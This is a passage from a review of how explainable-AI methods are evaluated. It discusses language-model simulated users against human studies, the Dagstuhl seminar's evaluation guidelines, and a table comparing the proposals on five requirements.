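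Martin and colleagues' simulations of the fraud study, a new application, reproduced the finding with real analysts that none of the three explanation methods significantly improved on the fraud score alone. This is only weak evidence for the simulations, because the researchers already knew the result, the samples were small, and a forecast that explanations make no difference would have done as well. The score alone ranked third of the four conditions for the simulated analysts, who lost 9.7% of revenue with it, but first for the real analysts, who lost 9.2%. The simulations also predicted individual analysts' decisions no better than the fraud score did.

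Sokol and Vogt object that simulated users are unlikely to produce meaningful results, because each setting where people use explanations is rich and unique. They describe the proposal as replacing people with large language models, but they cite an earlier paper by Chen and colleagues, whose simulated users were models trained for a single task. The objection applies to both kinds of model. A model trained on the right answers learns what information a person could get from an explanation, but this is little evidence of whether a hurried analyst will read it or a judge will consider it relevant.

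Language models might imitate people more closely, since they learned from human writing. *ConSim* (2025) used them for forward simulation on a scale impractical with people, but says they don't replace human studies. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus, on adaptations of five studies with people. The study compared only how the explanations ranked, because a model can get every score wrong and still rank the explanations correctly.

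A language model will rank two explanations in the same order as people's scores do if its errors for the two differ by less than the gap between those scores. In one of the five studies, people who learned about blood alcohol from counterfactual explanations scored 63.6%, and those given causal explanations scored 61.4%. A model that scored 10 points too high on the first and 9 too high on the second would keep the order, with 73.6% against 70.4%. If it scored 13 points too high on the second, that score would be 74.4% and the order would reverse. Most explanations differ little in their effects, so the model's errors have to be very similar.

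The results were mixed on the hardest task. In a study where 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a model, 12 of the 14 language models tended towards the right order of the three explanation types, but only five did so reliably. With three items, half of the possible orders correlate positively with the right one, so a positive tendency is easy to get by chance. Kenny and colleagues expect simulated users to complement user testing.

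Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, set a stricter standard. They studied reliance on AI answers without explanations. In the original experiment, people saw the start of an answer, worded with more or less certainty, and chose whether to rely on it or look the question up. Wang and Hu then tested language models in place of people. The best model was off by 22.5 percentage points on how often people relied on the AI, and by 8.3 points on how reliance differed between subjects such as law and mathematics. For those differences, they estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of 3.5 points, and that assuming the subject made no difference would give 4.6. These were open models well behind today's best, so newer ones may do better, but every simulated user should have to beat a forecast of no difference.

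### A seminar on standardising evaluation

Researchers could agree on how to choose among many measures instead of looking for one. Twenty researchers met for this purpose in spring 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes the outcome. One participant, Timo Speith, had reviewed 160 publications and found nearly 250 properties proposed for evaluating explanations, many of which overlapped or differed only in name.

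The group wrote shared definitions and tied the choice of measures to the purpose of the explanation. It recommended checking by computer that an explanation is faithful and stable (similar for similar inputs) before showing it to anyone. It also distinguished how well people think they understand a model from how well they actually understand it. For auditors, who check whether a system is fair or safe, the group considered team performance and reliance irrelevant and ranked understanding and faithfulness among the most important measures. For developers who want to improve a model, the main question is whether it gets better.

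The list for auditors also includes trust, on the grounds that an auditor should believe they trust the system. This is strange, because an explanation that exposed an unfair hiring system should lower an auditor's trust.

The seminar also produced three model experiments, on medical images, hiring and intensive care. In the intensive care experiment, nurses choose which patient gets a free bed, see the AI's ranking with or without an explanation, and may then change their choice. The AI is right 80% of the time, and researchers report results separately for its right and wrong advice. Using this design widely would remove some of the differences between studies that make results hard to compare, but it would also make many results specific to an AI with 80% accuracy. None of the three designs includes an empty or random explanation, so they could not show whether a benefit came from the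 explanation's content.

### How the proposals compare

The table scores these proposals, along with faithfulness metrics and forward simulation, on the five requirements.

| | Target fixed by the model | Separates the explanation's contribution | No credit for empty explanations | Same ranking across users | Forecasts results in new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness metrics | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the metric works as intended | Doesn't involve users | Poorly so far |
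| Forward simulation | Yes | Yes, with a no-explanation group | Yes, in the one set of experiments that checked | Little evidence | Little evidence |
| Quality within a user group | No, takes faithfulness for granted | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure | Only within the group | Untested |
| Separate tests of components | Yes, for the algorithm | Partly | Yes, through the test of correctness | Doesn't expect it | Untested |
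| Bayesian Teaching | Yes, if the target is the model's behavior | Yes | In principle | No, needs a learner model for each group | Untested |
| Theory of reading heatmaps | Yes | Yes | Untested | Untested | Only for new images in the same task |
| Value over a class of decisions | Only if the decision is about the model | Yes | Yes for computed value, no for measured effects | Only for ideal reasoners | Only after the results were known |
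| Simulated users | Depends on the question | Yes, with a no-explanation baseline | Little evidence | Ignores or poorly captures differences | Mixed, and only after the results were known |
| Dagstuhl guidelines | For faithfulness and understanding | Yes, with control groups | No, the designs don't check | No, chooses measures by use | Untested |

The two right-hand columns are the weakest and matter most for independence from context. Better controls within a study can satisfy the other three requirements, but only results from several populations and applications can show that a ranking holds across them.

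Researchers could test forecasts at little extra expense by using the many user studies they already run. Before each study, they could publish which of two explanations scores higher on each measure. A guess would be right half the time. If a measure's forecasts were right three times out of four, about 23 studies would usually be enough to show that it did better than guessing, provided each study was large enough to identify the better explanation.
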